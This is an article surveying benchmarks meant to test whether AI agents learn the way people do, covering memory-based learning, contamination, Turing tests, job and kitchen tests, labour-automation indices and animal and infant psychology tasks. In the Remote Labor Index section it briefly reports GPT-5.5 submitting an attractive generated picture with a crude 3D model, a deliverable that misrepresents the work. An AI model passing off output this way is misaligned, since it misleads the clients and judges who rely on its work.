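# Tests of human-like general learning in AI agents

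## What it means to test learning rather than skill

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks measure what a system can already do, such as answering chemistry questions or repairing software. A smaller group tests whether a system can learn the way people do, by picking up an unfamiliar task quickly, keeping what it learned and improving with experience. Some proposals also require the system to do this for days or weeks, or in a physical place with objects such as doors and dishes. The systems tested today are mostly agents, which are AI models that take an action, receive the result and act again. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of it.

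In 1968 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, described the field as the science of getting machines to do what would require intelligence in a person. John McCarthy, another founder, cared more about machines handling tasks that nobody had prepared them for. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that researchers had kept measuring progress toward Minsky's goal while hoping to reach McCarthy's. It argued that this matters because a machine can be skilled at a task without being good at acquiring new skills, while in people the two tend to go together.

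Nobody is born knowing chess, so when a person plays it well, we can safely conclude that they learned it with a mind that could have learned many other things. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a machine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but by Chollet's account, neither the program nor what its builders learned from writing it carried over to anything beyond similar board games.

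Chollet objects that developers can get a high score by giving a system prior knowledge or a great deal of practice. In the 1960s the program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, because its author had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles and written the solution into the code. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2 with just 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days.

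The extreme case is a deliberately crude learner, a big table that pairs every situation met so far with a good move and treats a new situation like the most similar one in the table. A video game can supply unlimited practice data, so the table would eventually play well despite being a terrible learner.

A high score may come from prior knowledge, long practice or fast learning, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. To address this, Chollet formally defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a learner gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. He also proposed a practical rule that test tasks should be new to both the system and its developers. Current models can do a far wider range of things than the older machines in these examples, but a high score still doesn't establish that they learn quickly. A model trained on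 a large share of the public internet brings much more prior knowledge to a test than Deep Blue did, and its users rarely know exactly what that knowledge includes.

### Two agents, ten attempts

In a hypothetical test, two agents each get ten attempts at booking freight through a shipping system, with new orders each time. Agent A scores 80% on every attempt, while Agent B improves from 40% on the first to 75% on the tenth.

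A scores higher than B on the first attempt, on the last attempt and on average (B averages 57.5% if it improves in a straight line). A company that needs its freight booked this week should choose A. But if the shipping system changes next month, A's unchanging score of 80 doesn't help predict how A would cope, whereas B has already improved at something it handled badly, gaining 35 points over nine steps, or a little under four points a step. A's result is evidence of how well it does the job now, while B's is evidence of how much it improves with experience.

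In 2016 Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues complained in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that nearly all evaluation measured performance at a single point in time. They wanted evaluations to plot performance against training time, or to report how much training time a system needs to reach a set performance level, such as 0.9. They also wanted measures of retention, transfer (whether learning one task helps with another) and interference (whether it hurts).

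Even a rising curve can mislead, though. B may have received easier orders as it went along, or more computing time. The standard check is to run B again with everything it has stored wiped before each attempt. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) writes the comparison as

ΔPₜ = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t)

where P_stateful(t) is the score at point t of the agent that kept its experience, and P_reset(t) is the score of the wiped copy on a matched task. If the wiped copy of B also reaches 75% on the tenth attempt, B learned nothing. If it gets 45%, stored experience accounts for 30 points.

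The difference can also be negative. The same paper ran the comparison on Mem0, a memory system for agents, using 50 fixed questions and a growing number of training dialogues. The agent with memory scored 7.1 points higher than the same agent with its memory wiped after 64 dialogues, but 13.9 points lower after 256. A test that only checks whether the memories are still there would not show that accumulated experience had made the agent worse.

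Psychologists met the same problem decades earlier. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reserve "learning" for what shows up in long-term retention or transfer, and use "performance" for what can be measured during practice. Performance is often a poor guide to learning, and can overstate or understate it. The paper describes early work on animals and motor skills in which learning occurred with no visible change in performance. So A's flat line doesn't prove that A learned nothing. A might have worked out the shipping system in the first few minutes of the first attempt, which a single score per attempt wouldn't show.

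Researchers who study human learning usually deal with this problem by waiting before they test. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* describes a retention test as one given a few hours or days after the last practice, so that temporary effects can wear off, and a transfer test as one given in a changed situation. Both tests can also be used on agents. If B's 30-point advantage over its wiped copy has shrunk to 20 points after a week of unrelated work, B has retained two thirds of what it gained. Moving B to another carrier's software would test transfer.

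### Where an agent keeps what it learns

"Wiping" an agent only makes sense once it is clear where its learning sits. There are three places.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Whatever is in the weights is available immediately, with no lookup, and may generalise beyond the case that produced it. Storing a lesson there is harder because it takes an optimisation procedure. Once the lesson has spread across the weights, it is difficult to find and even harder to delete.

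The context is the text the model is currently working from, including its instructions, the conversation and the latest results. Anything in it can affect the model's next action. The context is normally lost when the session ends, and performance can drop as it fills up, even well below the official limit.

Persistent state is everything the agent keeps outside its weights and can reuse, such as notes, memories and saved procedures. It lasts from one session to the next, and a person can read and correct it. Its weakness is that the agent may never retrieve the right note, even though it is stored, because newer or better-matching notes come up instead. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

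The harness is the software that feeds observations to the model, stores its memory and carries out its actions. A test result therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and the same model may score quite differently in a different harness.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of linked professional assignments, puts the whole arrangement into one update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

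Here n counts learning updates (one task may involve several). θₙ is the model's weights before the update, and sₙ is the state held outside the weights. The experience available to learn from, eₙ, consists of records of actions and their results, plus any examples, rewards or corrections. The update operator Uₙ takes θₙ, sₙ and eₙ and produces new weights θₙ₊₁ and new state sₙ₊₁.

In practice most agents run with frozen weights, which means that nothing changes the weights during use. The rule becomes

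(θₙ, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

and all the learning has to happen in s. Suppose the freight agent submits a booking and gets an error, because the date field wants the day first. The failed booking and the error message are eₙ. The harness saves a note about the date format, and sₙ₊₁ is the old state plus that note. θ is exactly what it was. Context fits in as well: it counts as part of s so long as something carries it forward. If the agent puzzles over a problem for an hour, solves it and keeps nothing, neither θ nor s has changed, and by this rule no learning took place, however good the answer was.

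*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for freezing the weights: retraining a large model after every session costs far too much, and training it on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode its general abilities. Some recent methods update the weights anyway. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts methods by whether they update the acting model's weights, its external memory or both, and there are examples of each.

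Papers also disagree about whether an agent with frozen weights can learn. *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) holds that an external database "prevents genuine learning" because it is disconnected from the weights, whereas *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* counts memory as learning if it improves later actions. The second view seems more workable for testing. A person who does better work because they keep a good notebook has improved in a way that an employer can measure, and comparing an agent with a copy whose memory has been wiped measures the same thing. Transfer tests can settle, case by case, whether lessons in external memory generalise as widely as lessons in the weights.

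One argument for external memory is that it avoids catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier skills caused by learning new ones. In 1989, researchers trained neural networks on one task after another and found that new updates to the shared weights could overwrite old knowledge. Research on continual learning, which means improving over a sequence of tasks while retaining what was learned before, has since focused largely on preventing this loss.

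Freezing the weights stops that mechanism, but something similar happens in the notes. Chen and colleagues tested GEPA, a method that rewrites part of an agent's standing instructions based on its results. They first gave the agent tasks where it had to ask the user for missing details, and its success rate on tasks of that kind rose from 53.8% to 69.3%. They then gave it tasks where the user supplied everything and needless questions counted against it. By the end of those, its success rate on the first kind had fallen back to 56.3%, because the new instructions had displaced the old ones.

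### Keeping the comparison honest

Chen and colleagues got those percentages from a held-out set, which consists of test tasks kept apart from the ones the agent learns on. For public benchmarks, a stricter sense of the term matters, in which the developers can't see the test tasks either. This is meant to prevent contamination, which occurs when test material, or close copies of it, is in a system's training data.

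Contamination has already affected a widely used test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from public code repositories, and for a while companies routinely reported scores on it when announcing new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company probed three leading models, including its own, for traces of the test. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, did so for one problem from little more than the task's ID number. OpenAI compares this to students seeing an exam paper beforehand, who may not memorise the answers but will do better than students who never saw it. The company stopped reporting the score and called for more privately written tests.

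In Chollet's terms, part of the models' score came from prior knowledge, which nobody had intended to give them. This is especially a problem for tests of learning, because an agent that has already seen the tasks does too well on its first attempt and has little left to learn.

The human baseline is the measured human performance against which people compare an AI's score. Knowing how well people do may be enough for a test of skill, but a test of learning also requires knowing how much practice they had and what they knew at the start, since a professional and a first-timer give very different baselines. Chollet adds that a fair comparison shouldn't depend on knowledge that only humans pick up, or on reaction speed, where machines have an advantage unrelated to intelligence.

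### What ordinary benchmarks left out

Three properties come up again and again in proposals for better tests: continuous operation, improvement over time, and learning through a body.

Tests lacked continuous operation largely because they were short. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, notes that existing suites often stop an agent after minutes or a few hours. It argues that agents usually solve short tasks from memory, so they have little chance to explore, change strategy or build on earlier failures. Its own tasks run for at least 12 hours, and the recorded effort of human experts averages 57.2 hours per task. However, a rising score over a long run does not by itself show learning. *EdgeBench* plots the best score so far, which can never fall and would also rise if an agent simply kept trying at random. Better evidence of learning is that continuous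 runs outperformed independent restarts.

Benchmarks have missed improvement over time because of how they calculate scores. As *Continual Learning Exam* points out, the usual suite presents and scores each task separately, then averages the results. This gives clean statistics, but an agent that learns a great deal between the first task and the hundredth may get the same average as one that learns nothing. In many suites, the agent retains nothing from one task to the next anyway. Even if the test environment preserves the effects of earlier actions, as when a calendar keeps its appointments, that doesn't show that the agent has become more capable.

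Bieger and colleagues define an agent as a body, with sensors and actuators, plus a controller that does the job of a mind. They observe that AI research mostly builds controllers and leaves bodies to robotics. An embodied agent senses and acts through a body, in a simulated or a real physical world. It is reasonable to leave the body out of a learning test, because when a household robot drops the same cup five times, the cause may be its vision or grip rather than how it learns. *EdgeBench* excludes tasks whose main difficulty is visual for this reason.

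The exclusion is a drawback because practice is hardest to get in the physical world. A game can generate as many training situations as a developer can pay for, but a car or a kitchen robot has to get much of its experience in real time. Chollet cites earlier research on a driving model for which 30 million recorded situations were not enough.

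## Tests taken from human life: conversation, jobs, kitchens and classrooms

Long before large language models, AI researchers proposed testing machines on ordinary human activities, such as holding a conversation, doing a job, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or getting a degree. As with chess, success at these shows that a person can learn, but it may not show that a machine can. Each test can be passed in some way that doesn't require much learning.

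### Conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and must decide which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell. Turing meant this as a general measure of intelligence, since the interrogator can ask about almost any human activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes Turing's forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

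A chatbot can pass the Turing test by lowering the interrogator's expectations. In 2014, news reports announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed. Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test, Bring on the Turing Decathlon* recounts that the program fooled only a third of its interviewers, by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with limited English.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a much better controlled version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator chatted with another participant and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. A system's win rate is how often interrogators chose it over the real person, so random guessing would give 50%.

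| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 more than passed, since interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. But it needed the persona, instructions to act like a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world.

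That sounds a lot like Goostman. Jones and Bergen reply that a machine can't win a three-way game through tricks of style alone, because it has to seem more human than the person it is up against. Even so, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk. Ignorance was also one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and intelligence at most indirectly.

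Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, argue that claims that a machine has passed the Turing test are premature. They followed Turing's original instructions more closely, and only one of their participants misidentified the machine. But they tested the older GPT-4, so it's hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the rules and how much from the model.

Neither result provides much evidence about learning. The median game in Jones and Bergen's study had eight messages. An interrogator could use them to teach both witnesses an invented card game and see which one learns it, but the rules don't require this.

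*Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?*, a 2008 paper by the psychologist Shane Mueller, helps explain what went wrong by separating competence from verisimilitude. Competence means doing a task at least as well as a typical human, while verisimilitude means that nobody could pick the machine's behaviour out from a set of human responses. The Turing test requires verisimilitude, so a machine that knows too much has to hide it. The proposals that followed mostly require competence.

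### Jobs

By 2005 critics had long complained that Turing's test relied too much on language and had too little to do with the physical world. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, found it paradoxical that the same critics then asked for even broader and harder tests.

In the same year, Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed an employment test that requires AI programs to do the jobs people do for pay. It measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his answer to colleagues who might find this too difficult: "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" His examples of jobs come from a US government list of more than 1,500 and include dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor. They also appear in the slides for Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial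 Intelligence & Cognitive Science*.

Nilsson first asked for programs that do the jobs, but soon settled for the *capability* to automate them, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *What is AGI?* (2013) points out. Part of his reason was that many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

Developers could exploit a loophole by writing a separate program for every job on the list. Nilsson anticipated this and argued against it. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his argument at length. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans can do. He thought developers should begin with a system that has as few built-in abilities as possible. He admitted that even this minimum would be extensive, and said it had to include the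 ability to improve through learning.

The idea of educating a machine goes back to Turing, who suggested in 1950 that it might be better to simulate a child's mind and then educate it than to simulate an adult's. In 2008 Nilsson listed education as one of six approaches that AI had tried, and said we would have to wait and see which succeeded.

But Nilsson's test measures only whether a system can do a job, although his argument is about how it comes to do it. A system with a thousand jobs built in would get the same score as one that people had taught a thousand jobs.

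MIRI proposed making the test practical with a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. It concedes that this is a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass a long list of such exams. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, also warns that people who write exams for humans take for granted that whoever sits them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A program that passes the written driving exam may be unable to recognise a wet road, an ability that an examiner can assume in a person.

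### Kitchens

In a 2007 interview, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and others turned the remark into a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence.

Adams and colleagues worked out the details. The robot starts at the front door of a typical home and has to knock or ring, explain itself and wait for an invitation. Then it must find the kitchen, locate the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has no special knowledge of robotics and may answer questions but not help physically. The robot should also cope if it knocks on the wrong door or if parts are missing. For instance, it might have to work out that a drip pot still works without its top but a percolator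 doesn't.

By the article's estimate, most ten-year-olds could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of demonstrations and practice. Passing would show that a robot can combine vision, speech, planning and object handling in a home that nobody prepared for it.

Adams and colleagues thought cheating would be extremely difficult. Developers could store a database of every coffee machine ever made, but programming the hand movements for every machine in every kitchen would cost too much, so the only affordable approach would be to build a robot that learns. This argument rests on an assumption about costs, and MIRI's essay describes a similar assumption that proved wrong. An AI scientist in the 1960s might well have seen a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, because driving seems to require so much judgement in the moment. Google got its cars to drive partly by mapping almost every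 road in advance. Similarly, a robot with enough recorded practice in enough kitchens might make good coffee in a new one without being any better at learning other tasks, such as ironing.

### Classrooms

Goertzel's robot college student test is more demanding. To pass, a robot must enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as the other students and get its degree. Someone who does this has learned dozens of subjects over several years, from lectures, books, classmates and their own mistakes.

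However, a degree certifies what a student knows at the end, and universities rarely check how much of it the student knew on arrival. A language model may have read most of the textbooks during training, so it could pass many of the exams without learning anything at the university.

Adams and colleagues describe a high-school version that comes closer to measuring learning. The agent appears as an avatar on a big screen in a real classroom and receives the lesson in simplified symbolic form, with hidden staff handling speech and gesture recognition if necessary. It starts with a few basic concepts, such as number, variable and function, and works through a textbook using only the techniques the book teaches. Evaluators look at its answers, how it approaches problems, and whether its presence helps or hinders the human students. The test is difficult to run today because nobody can ensure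 that a current model starts with only those basic concepts and doesn't already know the rest of algebra.

In the AI preschool, a robot or a virtual agent in a simulated world spends its time among blocks, balls, other objects and a circle of chairs for talking with people. It is meant to show the same kinds of thinking as a young child, though it need not copy a child's behaviour exactly. Evaluators can adapt the many tests psychologists already have for young children. In one, Ben moves a ball to a different box while Sam is out of the room, and the agent has to say where Sam will think the ball is.

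Adams and colleagues printed that puzzle in full, so a model that has read it, or one of the many puzzles like it, may only need to remember the answer. Another of their preschool tasks is much harder to pass from memory. The agent has to learn to build a block structure, such as a pyramid, faster when it gets spoken instruction as well as demonstrations and rewards than when it gets only demonstrations and rewards. An agent that already knows how to build pyramids would fail, because the instruction wouldn't help it learn faster.

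Few of these childhood tests got far past the design stage. Mueller designed a "Cognitive Decathlon" of about 20 tasks at the level of a two-year-old, including finding hidden targets, copying hand movements and learning nouns. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the design but not for the later phases of the program, so nobody had run it on a machine.

### Milestones instead of a final exam

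The article by Adams and colleagues grew out of a 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, where researchers with very different approaches tried to agree on how to measure progress. They shared neither a starting point nor a target, so they first drew a map and then placed the tests on it.

One axis of the map follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described four stages in a child's thinking: sensing and moving, forming mental images and language, basic logic, and abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children learn from other people. It runs from turning speech into silent thought, through doing things with a teacher's help, to using cultural tools such as books and calculators. Full human-level intelligence, treated as equivalent to passing Nilsson's test, is at the far corner. Between infancy and that corner are the preschool, reading lessons, understanding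 stories and scenes, school and the coffee test. Learning to play unfamiliar video games covers a wide band because games range from *Pong* to *Half-Life*.

They had practical reasons for preferring many milestones to a single contest. A contest has to put tasks in order, and any order favours somebody's approach. Roboticists tend to start with perception and movement, while researchers who work on logic start with language and inference. They also doubted that any one competition could cover the full range of tasks. Earlier goals for the field had also proved misleading. In 1976, for example, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a grandmaster-strength chess program would put machine "ultra-intelligence" almost within reach.

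A long list of tests has the same loophole as the employment test. An agent could pass with what Adams and colleagues call a "big switch statement", a simple program that recognises which task it faces and hands it to a specialist program. They recommend drawing the environment from a broad class, so that the agent faces an arbitrary preschool rather than one its developers have studied. They also say that many of the tasks would require even the specialist programs to do a good deal of learning. This second answer works only if the scoring checks that learning took place, and they leave most of the scoring for later. As a rough standard, they suggest that good performance on tasks covering half of their 14 areas of ability, in several scenarios, would justify a claim of "very substantial progress".

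### How much paid work AI can do

Researchers can now estimate something close to Nilsson's fraction, at least for work done on a computer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on the job site Upwork, in fields including product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers keep 230 projects private to prevent contamination.

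Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%. By then, models were already near human parity on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing and web research. Results therefore depend heavily on which tasks are chosen.

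The rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's model Fable 5 reached 15.8% by mid-2026. The newest standings from Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, put Anthropic's Opus 5.5 first with 21.25% (51 of 240 projects) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 20.83% (50 projects).

Some of the increase comes from the harness. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its drafts. It still needed human judges, because an automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a redesigned bathroom along with an attractive picture made by an image generator. A judge would have to open the 3D model to notice that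 the picture did not come from it.

The same results are hard to fit to any map based on human development. Agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. Some work that would take a person hours took the agents minutes, but they failed at tasks a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

The benchmark also leaves out much of what having a job involves. The researchers excluded physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear. The agent receives all the files and instructions for each project at the start, and has no chance to improve with experience on the job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks, including this one and GDPval, for the research group Epoch AI. They expect progress on all three to track real usefulness, but say the tasks are too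 self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

For physical work, the fraction depends almost entirely on what counts as being able to do a job. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings, which do not include an unfamiliar kitchen. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. Nilsson's relaxed wording requires only the capability to automate, so the higher figure applies.

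### Knowing the job already

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI test, which includes some training. The subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, uses a computer with a browser and video calls. A judge designs several days of work and reveals none of it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

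Ng objects to ordinary benchmarks mainly because developers end up tuning their models to a fixed set of questions, which covers only a small part of intelligence. Turing's interrogators could ask whatever they liked, and Ng wants to keep that freedom but drop the deception. In the Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing test contest, for example, programs needed to fake human typing errors to fool the judges. Ng also hopes to counter exaggerated claims about AGI, and would be pleased if every system failed.

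On the forum for *The Batch*, the newsletter that carried the proposal, one reader doubted that a judge could invent anything new enough. Call-centre software looks like other software, and callers complain about familiar things. A model might therefore pass by recombining patterns from its training data, without learning anything during the test's training days. The reader conceded that a system that did this as well as a person would still be extremely valuable.

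For Ng that value is the point, since a main goal of AI development is to do useful work. An employer who needs calls answered has little reason to care when the system learned to answer them. This reply is partly fair, but matching a human on a test is also different from being useful. Davis notes that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of filling a person's place in it. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge University AI centre, describes an article in *Science* that objects more broadly to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human.

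The reply also works best for a job that stays the same. If the company launches a product that is absent from the training data, then changes its refund rules a month later, the employer does care whether the system can learn, and a pass based on old knowledge is poor evidence that it can.

Ng's test could measure this by adding a comparison with an untrained copy of the system, much as researchers compare an agent with a wiped copy. The judge would invent the product and the refund rules, give one copy the training days, and have an identical copy take calls without training. The judge could then compare the trained copy's advantage with the difference between trained and untrained people.

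## Tests taken from animal and infant psychology

Crows and five-month-old babies can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists study their understanding of the physical world by watching what a crow does to get food and how long a baby looks at an object that seems to vanish. AI researchers have adapted both methods. A language model can write a correct sentence about a ball that has rolled behind a wall because it has read many similar sentences, but that alone doesn't enable it to reach the ball. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) remark that language models can do physics homework but might not find their way to the classroom. They add that nobody had shown that written tests of physical common sense have construct validity, meaning that they measure the ability their designers intend.

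### An arena with food in it

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simulated animal laboratory. The agent is a ball in a fenced arena 40 times as wide as itself. It can roll forwards or backwards and turn, and it sees through a single camera. Green and yellow spheres are food and earn points, while red spheres and red patches of floor lose points and end the attempt. The agent also loses points slowly over time. Experimenters can add ramps, tunnels, pushable boxes, and opaque or transparent walls, and can turn off the lights.

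There are 300 tasks in ten categories. Food gives every subject a known reason to act, as it does in a real laboratory. An agent that ignores hidden food may not know it is there, or may never have learned to go after food at all, so the first category checks that it collects food in plain view. In a detour task, for example, the agent can see food through a transparent wall but has to move away from it to get around the wall. Other tasks involve crossing the arena in the dark from memory, choosing between two amounts of food, or using an object as a tool. According to Beyret and colleagues, nematode worms could solve some of the easiest tasks, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees solve the hardest.

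Developers received the arena and its objects and could train their agents on any arrangement, but the organisers kept the test tasks secret until the competition ended. A small maze experiment shows why this secrecy matters. Beyret and colleagues trained one agent on randomly generated mazes of a single type. It solved 99% of new mazes of that type, but only 78% of slightly larger mazes, 55% of scrambled ones and 41% of circular ones. A second agent, which had trained among scattered walls and never seen a maze, solved 64% of the mazes that the first agent had trained on and 39% of the circular ones. Most of the first agent's advantage was therefore limited to the kind of maze it already knew.

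One category tests object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. A simple task of this kind could run as follows:

1. The agent faces two identical opaque walls, with a piece of food at the top of a ramp between them.
2. The food rolls down the ramp and disappears behind the left-hand wall.
3. The agent now sees two walls and no food.
4. It has enough time to look behind one wall, but not both.
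5. It passes if it gets the food before time runs out.

An agent that always goes left would pass this version, so the food has to roll to the right in half of the trials. An agent with no memory might also pass by continuing in the direction it was heading when the food vanished. The designer can rule this out with a barrier that forces the agent to turn away before it can approach either wall.

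### Children, programs and language models

More than 60 entrants competed in the Animal-AI Olympics in 2019. Halfway through, the best agents scored about 40%. They did fairly well at navigating and choosing between rewards, but much worse at finding hidden objects and planning ahead.

Beyret and colleagues put human performance close to 100%, but Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, 2022) pointed out that nobody had tested this. Researchers often overestimate how easy such tasks are for people. Children, for example, don't reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are eight to ten years old. Voudouris and colleagues therefore turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level of difficulty, into online games for children aged six to ten. Their abstract reports 52 children, but later papers that use the data report 59.

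The children did significantly better than a sample of 30 AI agents on most of the tests, and better than the competition's two top scorers, ironbar and Trrrrr. Children and agents did about equally well at basic navigation. The agents did worse on detours, hidden objects, and working out where food must be by ruling out the places where it isn't. Both groups did badly at using tools, so a low score on those tests is weak evidence of a difference between an AI and a child.

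The tasks were new to both groups, but the children had spent years moving among real walls and ramps. *The Animal-AI Environment*, a later article with the same title as Beyret and colleagues' paper, reports that Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps. The comparison therefore shows who coped better with a new situation, not who learned faster from a given amount of experience. The tasks also require little learning during the test itself. Beyret and colleagues left tasks that require more of it to future versions.

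Mecattaf and colleagues later gave the same 40 tasks to three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with three attempts at each task and no extra training. Each model received a picture of the arena and its current score, then replied with short commands, such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go forward ten units", and could also write down its reasoning. The models could do tasks of this kind, but the children did better.

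Part of the gap may come from the harness. The models received no new pictures while their commands were running, so a model that chose a long roll across the arena could not see what changed along the way. A child playing the game sees the food move the whole time. The models also date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026.

### Measuring surprise

Infants tend to look longer at events that shouldn't happen, even before they can crawl. In the violation-of-expectation method, researchers show an infant a possible event and a closely matched impossible or unlikely one, then compare how long the infant looks at each.

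In a 1998 study, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left instead of a toy bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. Infants of five and nine months looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, than when it reached right for the ball. They seem to have expected the hand to go for the same toy, wherever it was. If they had been reacting only to an unfamiliar movement, they should have looked longer at the reach to the right.

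Decades of such experiments support the idea of core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, space, number and agents that developmental psychologists find in young infants. (Chollet later designed puzzles that need little knowledge beyond this.) *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) lists some of the notions about objects and the infant studies behind them. Objects don't vanish when something covers them, jump from place to place or pass through each other, and they fall if nothing supports them.

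Looking time has no direct equivalent in a machine, so researchers use prediction error. A video model receives the first part of a clip and predicts what comes next, and the error is the difference between its prediction and what the clip contains. The score for a matched pair of clips is

S = E_impossible − E_possible

where E is the average error on each clip. A positive score counts as correct, and guessing would give 50% correct over many pairs. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) spells out the assumption behind this, which is that a model whose predictions follow real physics should make smaller errors on possible events. "Surprise" is only a name for the error, and it doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

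### What a baby expects of other people

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to test expectations about agents. The agents are simple shapes that move around a grid seen from above. Each test shows the system eight short videos in which a shape behaves consistently, for example by always going to the same one of two objects, and then a ninth with an expected or an unexpected ending. Before the tests, the researchers trained several neural networks on 80% of 28,000 simpler episodes and used the rest to check that the training had worked. The scores below are for the network that predicted video frames.

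| What the network has to predict | Correct |
|---|---|
| A shape goes to the object it has preferred, even after the objects swap places | 47.6% |
| One shape's preference doesn't tell us what a new shape will prefer | 50.3% |
| A shape that has moved efficiently takes an efficient path | 99.9% |
| A shape that has moved inefficiently may do anything | 50.1% |
| With no barrier, a shape goes straight to its goal and ignores the key | 99.7% |
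| A shape fetches the key only when a barrier blocks its goal | 62.9% |

The network scored high only on tasks it could solve with the single rule that shapes take the shortest path to an object. It did no better than guessing when the answer depended on what a particular shape had done in the previous eight videos. In about 70% of preference trials, this network and a related one predicted that the shape would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before. So both failed the part of the test closest to quick learning, which is picking up a fact about an unfamiliar agent from a few examples.

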